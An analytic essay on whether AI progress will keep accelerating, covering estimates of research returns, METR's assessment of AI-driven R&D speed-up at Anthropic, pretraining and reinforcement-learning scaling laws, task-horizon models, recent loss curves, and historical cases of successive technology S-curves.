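Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research inputs. Suppose a company's research inputs grow fourfold a year, as OpenAI's total computing power did in 2024 and 2025. If efficiency grows threefold a year, r is log 3 / log 4, or 0.79. If it grows sixfold, r is 1.29. The two published estimates of algorithmic progress therefore put r on opposite sides of the threshold, even with the same assumption about inputs.

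Another problem is that some algorithmic gains grow with scale. In a software-only explosion compute is nearly constant, so a new method can't benefit from larger training runs as the Transformer did. Davidson accepts that this biases estimates of r upwards, but thinks the bias is small if companies measure their progress every few months or every year, because compute grows only modestly between measurements. In his example, a company should test its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match the result, the real gain is 2.5-fold, not 3.3-fold.

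That correction reduces r by about a quarter, which would take an estimate of 1.29 down to 0.98. Davidson's numbers are made up, so this is not evidence of the true value of r. But a bias he considers minor could decide the outcome if r is close to 1. He asks AI companies to publish the comparison at constant compute, which only they can make.

### Has AI sped up AI research?

The strongest evidence that a feedback loop has started comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

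The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis. Including models from every developer gives 1.4, perhaps because the earlier scores understated Anthropic's models or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

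*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. On saturation, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Lorica limits this conclusion to the next year.

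Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders can check the benchmark trend but have to trust METR's judgment about the cause. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

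#### How much faster are the researchers?

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in research labour. Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Effective compute grows through training compute and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of that growth and training compute is still growing at the same rate, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour has increased, labour must have risen by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour. Cotra's final estimate is about a tenfold increase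 in labour, and she notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

A tenfold speed-up means that every researcher does ten days' work each day, which is worth far more than a tenfold increase in staff. Cotra writes that if the speed-up kept compounding, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. But the step about easier ideas is also a form of the saturation argument because, by Cotra's reasoning, AI has to provide a larger and larger boost just to keep progress at its new rate.

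#### Other explanations for the acceleration

Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI labour too much credit. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, which would also speed up progress. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is separate from research compute. With Greenblatt's exponents, if labour and research compute grew by the same factor, labour would produce 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% would give 44%, and Tadepalli's own estimate is also under 50%.

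Anthropic could settle whether those chips arrived. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among the measurements the company proposes to make for the public. If Tadepalli is right, a shortage of chips would slow the loop sooner than METR's attribution suggests.

A different explanation doesn't involve AI doing AI research. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observes that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 and puts the acceleration at 90%. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused it, and reinforcement learning for reasoning is a more likely cause. The scores of Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when they also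 began rising about twice as fast. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later.

This fits the public data well, and it would explain why METR's estimate is lower when it includes other developers. It fits less well with METR's view that causes other than AI explain more of the early acceleration than of the current acceleration, but the reasons for that view are redacted.

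### Doing tasks and making progress

Arvind Narayanan has long distinguished between automating tasks and speeding up progress. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the number of scientific papers has risen enormously without a matching rise in scientific progress, and argue that AI could widen the gap by making papers easier to produce. Similarly, in AI research, a rise in the share of code written by AI does not imply an equal rise in the pace of discovery.

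A large increase in coding output can lead to a much smaller increase in the rate of software progress. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding is half of a researcher's job and the other half hasn't changed, then in a simple model the researcher's total output is √8, or about 2.8, times as large. If the chips available for experiments also stay the same, Greenblatt's formula gives a 1.8-fold increase in the rate of software progress (2.8^0.55). The increase is even smaller if AI writes longer code than people do for the same purpose, or code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write.

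AI seems to have automated less of the work of deciding what to research. In its April 2026 description of Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from AI was concentrated in engineering rather than in research judgment. Its models have improved quickly since then. Naam reports that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had suggested.

METR's index doesn't measure AI's ability to find good ideas on its own. AI can double a company's pace by writing code, running experiments and fixing failures while people choose what to try. The calculation with r assumes that AI also chooses what to try.

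### Would the loop sustain itself?

Ramez Naam doubted the feedback loop long before these measurements existed. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. In the terms used above, that corresponds to an r × p of about 0.1 to 0.2. The product can be this low even if r is not tiny. With r = 1.3, for example, it falls in this range if each doubling of efficiency raises useful research effort by only 5% to 11%.

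One of Naam's observations suggests that such a weak return is possible. OpenAI's researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Each doubling of tokens therefore went with about 7% more experiments. But the number of experiments is a poor measure of research effort when chips are scarce. A laboratory with no spare chips can't run many more experiments however good its AI is, though it may choose better ones. Using more tokens also differs from having better researchers, since tokens are cheap enough that developers may use them on tasks of little value.

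Naam calls the estimate tentative and says it should change as better data arrives. He also expects AI to keep improving incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology, but he claims this improvement depends on companies continuing to add resources.

METR's finding doesn't refute that claim, because METR measured how fast one company's models are improving while the company adds chips, staff and better AI all at once. Naam asks what would happen if better AI were the only thing still growing. A tenfold increase in research labour could double the pace of progress this year, but the feedback loop could still be too weak to sustain itself, so that the extra progress fades as ideas become harder to find, as it does in the table for r = 0.7.

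They do conflict on a narrower point. In September Naam argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, partly on the grounds that better AI might be necessary just to maintain the existing pace. METR's central estimate, nearly twice the old pace over a whole year, is hard to reconcile with the idea that better AI only maintains the pace. Mowshowitz says that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still see steady progress with a single jump when Mythos arrived, but someone who also has the scores of its unreleased models cannot. The 1.4-fold estimate for all developers is easier to reconcile with Naam's argument.

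The explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If Anthropic has only caught up on reinforcement learning for reasoning, its scores should keep rising at about the current rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024, and then slow as that method nears its limits. If AI labour is driving a strong loop, the rate of improvement should keep increasing, even at a company whose supply of chips grows no faster than before. With a weak loop, the rate would increase at first and then fall back unless the company kept buying more chips.

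## What each further doubling of input buys

Progress could flatten even if computing power, text and algorithmic efficiency all kept growing on trend, because each further doubling might improve performance less than the one before. This happens in pretraining, where researchers can say fairly precisely how much smaller each gain is.

### The price of a lower error

If a developer always divides compute between model size and text in the best way, the scaling law needs only one input:

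L = E + k/C^γ

L is again the prediction error and E is its floor, while C is training compute. The second term is the reducible error. The constant k depends on the training method, and the exponent γ determines how quickly returns diminish. DeepMind's 2022 measurements for Chinchilla imply a γ of about 0.15.

With that exponent, doubling compute divides the reducible error by 2^0.15, or 1.11, so each doubling removes about a tenth of the reducible error that remains. Halving it takes 2^(1/0.15), or about 100, times the compute. Suppose a model has a floor of 1.7 and a reducible error of 0.4:

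| Training compute | Reducible error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.40 | 2.10 |
| 100× | 0.20 | 1.90 |
| 10,000× | 0.10 | 1.80 |
| 1,000,000× | 0.05 | 1.75 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the total error by 0.2 and the third lowers it by only 0.05. Returns diminish from the start but never reach zero. The curve has no early phase of acceleration and no inflection point, so it isn't an S-curve.

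How fast the error falls over time depends on how fast compute grows. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the reducible error halves every two years. Nesov expects compute to grow only 1.4-fold a year once budgets stop rising. At that rate, if algorithms also stopped improving, halving the reducible error would take nearly 14 years.

### Ord's argument

Toby Ord thinks these returns are extremely poor. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, he uses OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, in which error falls as the 0.05 power of compute. Halving the error from 6 to 3 therefore took about a million (2^20) times as much compute. If accuracy is the reciprocal of error, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the amount of text as the 11th power, and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists rarely see powers above 3 in problems they consider tractable.

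OpenAI's o1 chart looks even worse. Its compute axis is logarithmic, so equal gains in accuracy require exponentially more compute. Ord regards this as typical of brute force, where a program tries every possible solution. He adds that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and that people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources in any other field.

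The 20th power depends on how one measures error, though. OpenAI's 2020 law has no floor, which implies that all of the error is removable. In the example above, no amount of compute could halve the total error of 2.1, because the floor is 1.7, but a hundredfold increase would halve the reducible part. A floor would also explain why the Chinchilla paper's curve bends on a log-log plot, which Ord takes as a sign of even worse scaling.

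Returns diminish steeply on all these measures, but the value of a given fall in error can vary, as Ord accepts. He thinks the scaling laws impressed people like Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever because there was so much room to raise spending, and because the result might be machines that could do more than half of all human work. If each model earns enough to pay for the next, a company can keep scaling up until it runs short of something other than money, such as power, chips or text.

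#### Do better algorithms change the shape?

Finally, Ord argues that better algorithms don't fix the problem. If researchers cut the compute needed for a given result threefold every year, they lower the constant k but leave the exponent unchanged, so the next gain still requires multiplying compute by as much as before.

Even where this is true, it matters less for forecasts than it sounds, because the constant falls every year. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the reducible error falls by 24% a year without extra compute.

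The claim also has exceptions. Gundlach and colleagues found that the switch to the Transformer helped more at larger scales, so it improved the exponent as well as the constant. But Ord was writing about the refinements that researchers make from year to year, and the Transformer dates from 2017. Reasoning models are a more recent candidate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that they brought a one-time jump in performance and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models. But that rate is per year, and developers were rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning, so each unit of compute may not have produced more improvement than before. Researchers have to vary the method and the compute independently to separate their effects.

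### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, did this for reinforcement learning. They trained models on maths problems with checkable answers and fitted an S-curve with an explicit ceiling to the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the model's success rate on problems it hasn't trained on, and R₀ is its success rate at the start. A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

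This is Verhulst's logistic curve with the logarithm of compute in place of time. B was about 2 for the best recipe, so each doubling of compute multiplies the ratio of gain made to gain remaining by about four (2²). A model at the midpoint has made 50% of its possible gain. One more doubling takes it to 80%, a second to 94% and a third to more than 98%. After that, extra compute adds almost nothing, whereas in pretraining each doubling keeps removing a tenth of the remaining reducible error.

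The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers held back 1,000 problems for testing and had the model try each one 16 times. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of that run, and it closely predicted the second half.

They also changed one part of the training recipe at a time:

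| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | |
| Different formula for turning rewards into updates | Rose by a large margin | |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens rather than 14,000 | Rose | Slower at first |
| More problems in each update | Rose | Slower at first |
| Much larger model | Rose by a large margin | Passed the small model with a sixth of the compute |
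| Less idle time between writing answers and learning from them | Little change | Much faster |
| Different ways of averaging and normalising rewards | Little change | Mainly affected speed |

So Ord's claim doesn't hold for reinforcement learning in general, because several changes in method raised the ceiling itself. It does better as a description of refinements to a recipe that is already good. When Khatri and colleagues began with their best recipe and undid one improvement at a time, the ceiling barely moved and the main cost was speed. (Three repeats of the same recipe gave ceilings that differed by about 0.02, so small changes mean little.)

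This kind of ceiling is specific to a particular recipe, model and set of problems. No success rate can exceed 100%, but the best recipe for the small model levelled off well below that, at about 61%. A shortage of problems may be part of the reason, since the runs repeatedly used the same set of about 52,000, including ones the model had already mastered. Dropping the problems that the model had learned to solve at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling.

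It is also uncertain how often developers reach the plateau. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), it usually appears only in a late stage that most runs with limited compute never reach. Before then, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-curve. Both explain more than 99% of the variation on average, and both extrapolate reliably to about twice the compute in maths, but less reliably in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues' longest run also tested their forecast over a single doubling. As with any S-curve, the ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

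Reinforcement learning compute could grow quickly at first because it began as a small share of the total. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model as for pretraining, so reinforcement learning compute could grow about 27-fold before matching pretraining. They put the increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 at more than tenfold, and two increases of that size would be more than enough for DeepSeek to reach that point. After that, reinforcement learning compute can't grow much faster than the total compute budget.

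### Small errors and long tasks

A small fall in a model's error rate can make it much more useful. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show this with a simple model of a long task. Every step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened at earlier steps, and the AI never corrects a mistake, so a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then p^n. Setting p^n equal to 0.5 and solving for n gives the length of task that the AI completes half the time:

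H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

When errors are rare, H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the AI can handle. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would look like a plateau on a test of single steps, but it lets the AI handle tasks ten times as long. The usable length also depends on how much reliability the user needs. As the last column shows, a user who can accept only one failure in a hundred can give an AI that is 99.9% accurate per step tasks of only ten steps.

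This answers the objection that small reductions in error are worthless, but those reductions still take just as much compute. If the error rate per step fell in proportion to the reducible error in pretraining, doubling the length of tasks would still take about 100 times the compute. Actual progress has been much faster. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's estimate that the time horizon doubled every seven months. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, each doubling of the horizon took only about four times the effective compute. Under that assumption, better text prediction can account for only a small part of the growth in time horizons, and the rest must have come from elsewhere, such as training models to reason and to check their work.

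#### When errors are not independent

Both simplifying assumptions are wrong in practice, in opposite directions. An AI that is right 99% of the time and catches nine out of ten of its own mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it can complete tasks ten times as long. But mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, which shortens the tasks it can complete.

Sinha and colleagues found the second problem using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when the models answered without reasoning first, even the best one, which had 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy on the total within 15 turns. At a constant error rate, that would mean about 95% accuracy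 per turn, well below its nearly perfect start.

Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because the conversation grew longer and partly because models that saw their own earlier mistakes made more of them. Larger models lasted longer, but size alone didn't stop earlier mistakes from leading to new ones, whereas reasoning did. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's V3 could not complete four steps in one turn, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

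The benefit of larger models is less clear. Sinha and colleagues found no sign of diminishing returns to size, but they compared at most four sizes of any one model. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Eliassi-Rad (2026) found diminishing returns in a family of DeepSeek reasoning models working on arithmetic and algorithmic problems. The chance of success fell roughly exponentially with problem size, as a constant error rate would predict, but the problem size a model could handle grew more slowly than the model did. Larger models also did not systematically need fewer tokens to reach a correct answer.

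In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec drops the assumption of independence. Let p_i be the chance of doing step i well enough, given that all the earlier steps went well. The chance of finishing is the product of the p_i, or e^(−S), where S is the sum of −ln p_i over the steps. Ududec assumes that S grows roughly as a power of the number of steps, n. If S = a·n^α, the task length with a 50% chance of success is (0.69/a)^(1/α) steps.

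With α = 1, this is Sinha and colleagues' formula, and halving a doubles the length of the task. If later steps are less likely to fail than earlier ones, α is below 1 and the gain is larger. With α = 0.5, halving a makes the task four times as long. If errors make further errors more likely, α is above 1 and the gain is smaller. With α = 2, halving a makes the task only 1.4 times as long. Ududec fitted a model of this kind to METR's data, and it explained a pattern of similarities between AI models that METR's own formula does not. A similar pattern between tasks remains unexplained.

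### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves

Until November 2026, outsiders had little direct evidence of whether pretraining was levelling off at the leading companies. That month, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported OpenAI's measurements. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI developers to use the measure to agree on limits to progress.

The measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. OpenAI tested its models on code from its own software that the models had not trained on.

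The losses for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the newer model in this table come from Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*. The others, and the capability scores, come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | |
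| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| A newer model | 0.76 | |

#### Do the curves flatten?

OpenAI's loss curve looked almost flat for about three years and then dropped. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older.

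The plateau this curve showed at the end of 2025 was temporary, and it is one of the clearest such cases in AI. An analyst at the time could reasonably have concluded that pretraining was close to its ceiling, but would have been proved wrong within a year.

Some of the drop may come from how OpenAI measured it. Ord suspects an artefact because recent models train on more code and the test consists of code. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which can shift the scores, and it acknowledges that its test set is small. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* somewhat eases the concern about code. It reports that the losses of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, rose and fell closely together on code, web text and miscellaneous data.

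Raschka takes the curve as proof that pretraining is not plateauing, but would like to see it plotted against training compute instead of release date. That plot would matter here because a steeper fall per year might mean that OpenAI now gets more from each unit of compute, or only that it uses much more compute.

Nobody knows the floor either, and the effective compute behind the drop depends on it. If γ were 0.15 for this test too, an assumption made only for illustration, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 3 times the effective compute with a floor of 0, about 21 times with a floor of 0.5, and about 310 times with a floor of 0.65. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which ones. At the 2026 rate, a model at 0.76 would reach that range in about five or six months. But if the floor is just below 0.68, the last few hundredths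 would take by far the most compute.

Anthropic's loss has kept falling too. The curve that Kaplan published in December runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a sharp drop in loss for the November model and a much higher capability score than that of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Faisal notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Neither curve shows pretraining levelling off at the end of 2026.

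#### What loss leaves out

Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't reflect anything the model learns in later training. It also measures only how well the model predicts the next token of existing text, which leaves out any learned ability to work through a hard problem over thousands of tokens.

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1, which reasons at length, scores 15.5 points higher on the capability index. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. So OpenAI's models improved a great deal during the years when its loss curve was nearly flat. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

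Ivanov estimated how much progress is not explained by pretraining loss, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the pace (95% interval 35% to 75%) remained after accounting for pretraining loss. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a complete halt in pretraining gains would cut the pace of progress roughly in half, as long as gains from reinforcement learning and other later improvements did not also level off.

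## New methods taking over from exhausted ones

If pretraining stopped improving models, progress would depend on reinforcement learning, which has its own ceilings, and then on whatever researchers invent next. People who expect the trend to continue answer that long exponential trends have usually been made up of successive S-curves, one for each method. Engineers start on the next method before the current one flattens, so the total keeps climbing. If that is right, showing that one method is near its ceiling reveals very little about the trend.

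The best-known version of this reply is *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, using 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The machines relied on five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the end of the century. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and thought that three-dimensional circuits would take over.

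He also explains why successors keep arriving. Better computers help engineers design the next generation, and as computing gets cheaper, people spend more on improving it. He contrasts this with rabbits in Australia, whose numbers grew exponentially until they ran short of food and space. This feedback in computing explains why people look for a successor, and look harder as the industry grows, but it doesn't show that there is always one to find.

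### How stacked curves add up

Suppose performance is the product of three separate technologies, P = A × B × C. Then log P = log A + log B + log C, so their growth rates add, as they do for compute and algorithms. When one technology reaches its ceiling, its growth rate falls to zero, and the growth rate of P falls by the amount that technology had been contributing, unless another has begun to speed up.

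For example, let each technology eventually multiply performance by 100, or two orders of magnitude. By year t, it has contributed this many of them:

2 / (1 + e^(−(t − m)))

Here m is the technology's midpoint, the year in which it grows fastest. Two of the technologies have their midpoints in years 4 and 8. The table shows how fast total performance grows if the last one has its midpoint in year 12, and if it comes four years late:

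| Year | Yearly growth factor, last midpoint in year 12 | Yearly growth factor, last midpoint in year 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 14 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

When the last technology arrives on time, growth stays between 2.7-fold and 3.7-fold until year 12. On a logarithmic plot, this would look like a slightly bumpy straight line, although every part of it is an S-curve. When the last technology arrives four years late, growth nearly stops and then recovers, and performance reaches 100,000 times its starting level in year 16 instead of year 12.

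To keep the pace, each technology must also contribute the same *factor*, so each adds more than the last. From a starting level of 1, the three technologies add 99, then 9,900, then 990,000.

The gains from different technologies also have to multiply. They do in some of Kurzweil's examples, since a better circuit material, more efficient wiring and a new processor design each speed up a chip that already has the others. But transistors replaced vacuum tubes rather than multiplying their speed. A replacement doesn't improve on the best performance so far until it overtakes the old technology, so engineers have to start working on it long before then.

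### Four histories

How well successors have kept a trend going varies a lot:

| Trend | Growth before the bend | Growth after it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed per dollar | about 100% a year around 2000 | about 70% a year, 2000–2022 |
| Clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors | 45% a year, 1993–2004 | under 3% a year, 2004–2024 |
| Aircraft speed record | 9% a year, 1906–1939 | 4% a year, 1939–1976, then none |
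| Hard-disk density | about 90% a year at its fastest | about 11% a year, 2010–2024 |

#### Computing since relays

Physics limited the older technologies on Kurzweil's chart. Engineers could not keep shrinking vacuum tubes, for example, because each one needed a vacuum and a heated filament. Demand never ran out, because people kept finding new uses for cheaper computing, so there was always money to develop a replacement.

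He expected $1,000 to buy 2×10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain, by around 2023. In late 2022 Nvidia released the RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card that performs up to about 6.6×10^14 low-precision operations per second. That is about 4×10^14 per $1,000, or one-fiftieth of his forecast. Closing the gap would take seven years at the 70% rate in the table and nearly twelve at the 40% a year that Nesov expects from hardware.

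Growth stayed exponential for two more decades, on kinds of chip that barely existed when Kurzweil wrote, but it did not accelerate as he predicted. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in three dimensions, though processors are still mostly flat.

#### Transistor density and clock speed

Until about 2005, smaller transistors were also faster. The heat from a chip is roughly proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage. Each generation of smaller transistors needed less voltage, so designers could raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. Then transistors became so small that they leaked current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage further would have made the leakage worse. In 2004 Intel abandoned its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4. Physics was the main cause, but cost also mattered, because few buyers would pay for the elaborate cooling needed to run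 a chip faster.

Transistor density kept growing, though more slowly than before. Intel's Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors on 112 square millimetres, and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 had 80 billion on 814. Density therefore rose 88-fold in 18 years, doubling every 2.8 years rather than every two.

When clock speeds stalled, running many processors in parallel only partly replaced faster clocks. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make the whole program more than ten times faster. Programs that had to run in sequence lost most of their yearly improvement, but AI developers lost little because the calculations for training a neural network split up very well.

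#### Aircraft speed

The official airspeed record rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 km/h in 1939, all with propeller planes. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, so these planes could not get much faster. A jet took the record in 1945 at 976 km/h, and a Lockheed SR-71 set the current record of 3,530 km/h in July 1976. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander counts three or four generations of technology in this history and calls the last one ramjets, but the SR-71's engines were turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at top speed.

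Jets kept raising the speed record, but at less than half the earlier percentage rate. Air friction made each increase harder, and Lockheed had to build the SR-71 mostly from titanium to withstand the heat. Faster flight was still physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15, which a bomber carried aloft, had already reached 7,274 km/h in 1967. Alexander blames the final limit on a lack of economic and regulatory will. Satellites and missiles were doing much of the work that faster military aircraft might have done, and too few passengers would pay for supersonic travel to keep Concorde flying after 2003.

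The choice of measure matters here as well. If the trend of 1906–1939 had continued, aircraft would have reached orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, around 1980. Yuri Gagarin reached it by rocket in 1961, so the extrapolation would have been too low for the top speed of human travel. It would have been far too high for airliners, most of which still cruise at about 900 km/h.

#### Hard disks

For hard disks, the new method came late. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) cites a rule, named after Mark Kryder, then technology chief at the disk maker Seagate, that storage density grows 1,000-fold every 10.5 years. A disk stores each bit in a cluster of magnetic grains. If the grains are too small, ordinary heat can flip their magnetization and erase the data. A material whose magnetization is harder to flip prevents this, but the disk's recording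 head can't write to it.

Seagate solved this by heating each spot with a laser while writing. The company once expected to sell such disks by about 2010, but shipped them in volume only in 2024. In the meantime, the capacity of a single platter in the largest drives quadrupled in a little over 13 years, from about 750 gigabytes to 3 terabytes. Physics caused the slowdown, and weaker demand probably prolonged it, because laptops were switching to flash memory and disk makers had less revenue to invest.

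### What larger studies found

Four cases chosen because they are interesting can't show how often a successor arrives on time, or even whether S-curves are the usual pattern. In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the standard picture on 14 technologies in four markets. In that picture, a new technology starts out performing worse than the old one, follows a single S-curve, overtakes the old one once and ends above it. They found that performance typically stayed flat for a long time and then jumped, contrary to the single S-curve, and that rival technologies overtook each other several times or not at all.

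Their 2012 study with James and Zhu turned this into a forecasting test, using 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers, computer memory and car batteries. For each technology, the researchers hid the last five years of data and tested how well several models predicted them. The models included an exponential curve representing Moore's and Kryder's laws, three kinds of S-curve, and the researchers' own "step and wait" model. This last model uses the history of the technology and of similar ones to predict how long performance will stay flat and how large the next jump will be.

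The step-and-wait model predicted better than the traditional curves. Sood and colleagues also found that neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law held across markets, or even for every technology within a single market. Newer technologies improved faster than older ones, which gives Kurzweil some support. But when more technologies competed in a market, each improved in smaller steps with longer waits between them, perhaps because the technologies shared the available money and researchers.

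Part of the flatness comes from the method. The researchers recorded the best *commercial* product each year, so steady progress in a laboratory would show up as a flat line followed by a jump. Even so, the pattern gives both sides of the AI debate reason for caution, because a few flat years are weak evidence of a ceiling and one large jump is weak evidence that exponential growth has returned. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which barely moved for three years and then fell steeply, looks much more like step and wait than like an S-curve.

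#### Curves that depend on what people expect

Clayton Christensen concluded from his two-part 1992 study of disk drives that progress sometimes stops because engineers forecast that a technology is mature and move their effort elsewhere. The first part found that individual components followed S-curves, but that these flattened at different levels in different firms. Some firms got far more out of an old component than rivals who had already given up on it. The second part, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S‐Curve. Part II*, found that newcomers had the advantage in new ways of arranging a drive's parts, but not in new components.

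Expectations can also keep a trend going. Sood and colleagues cite Gordon Moore's view that Moore's law drove chip makers to invest heavily to keep up with it. The economist Joshua Gans develops a similar idea in theory. He treats the S-curve as a range of possible outcomes that depend on how far a start-up explores new approaches before exploiting one. If this applies to AI, a widespread belief in saturation could cause some of the predicted slowdown by making investors less willing to pay for the next generation of data centers.

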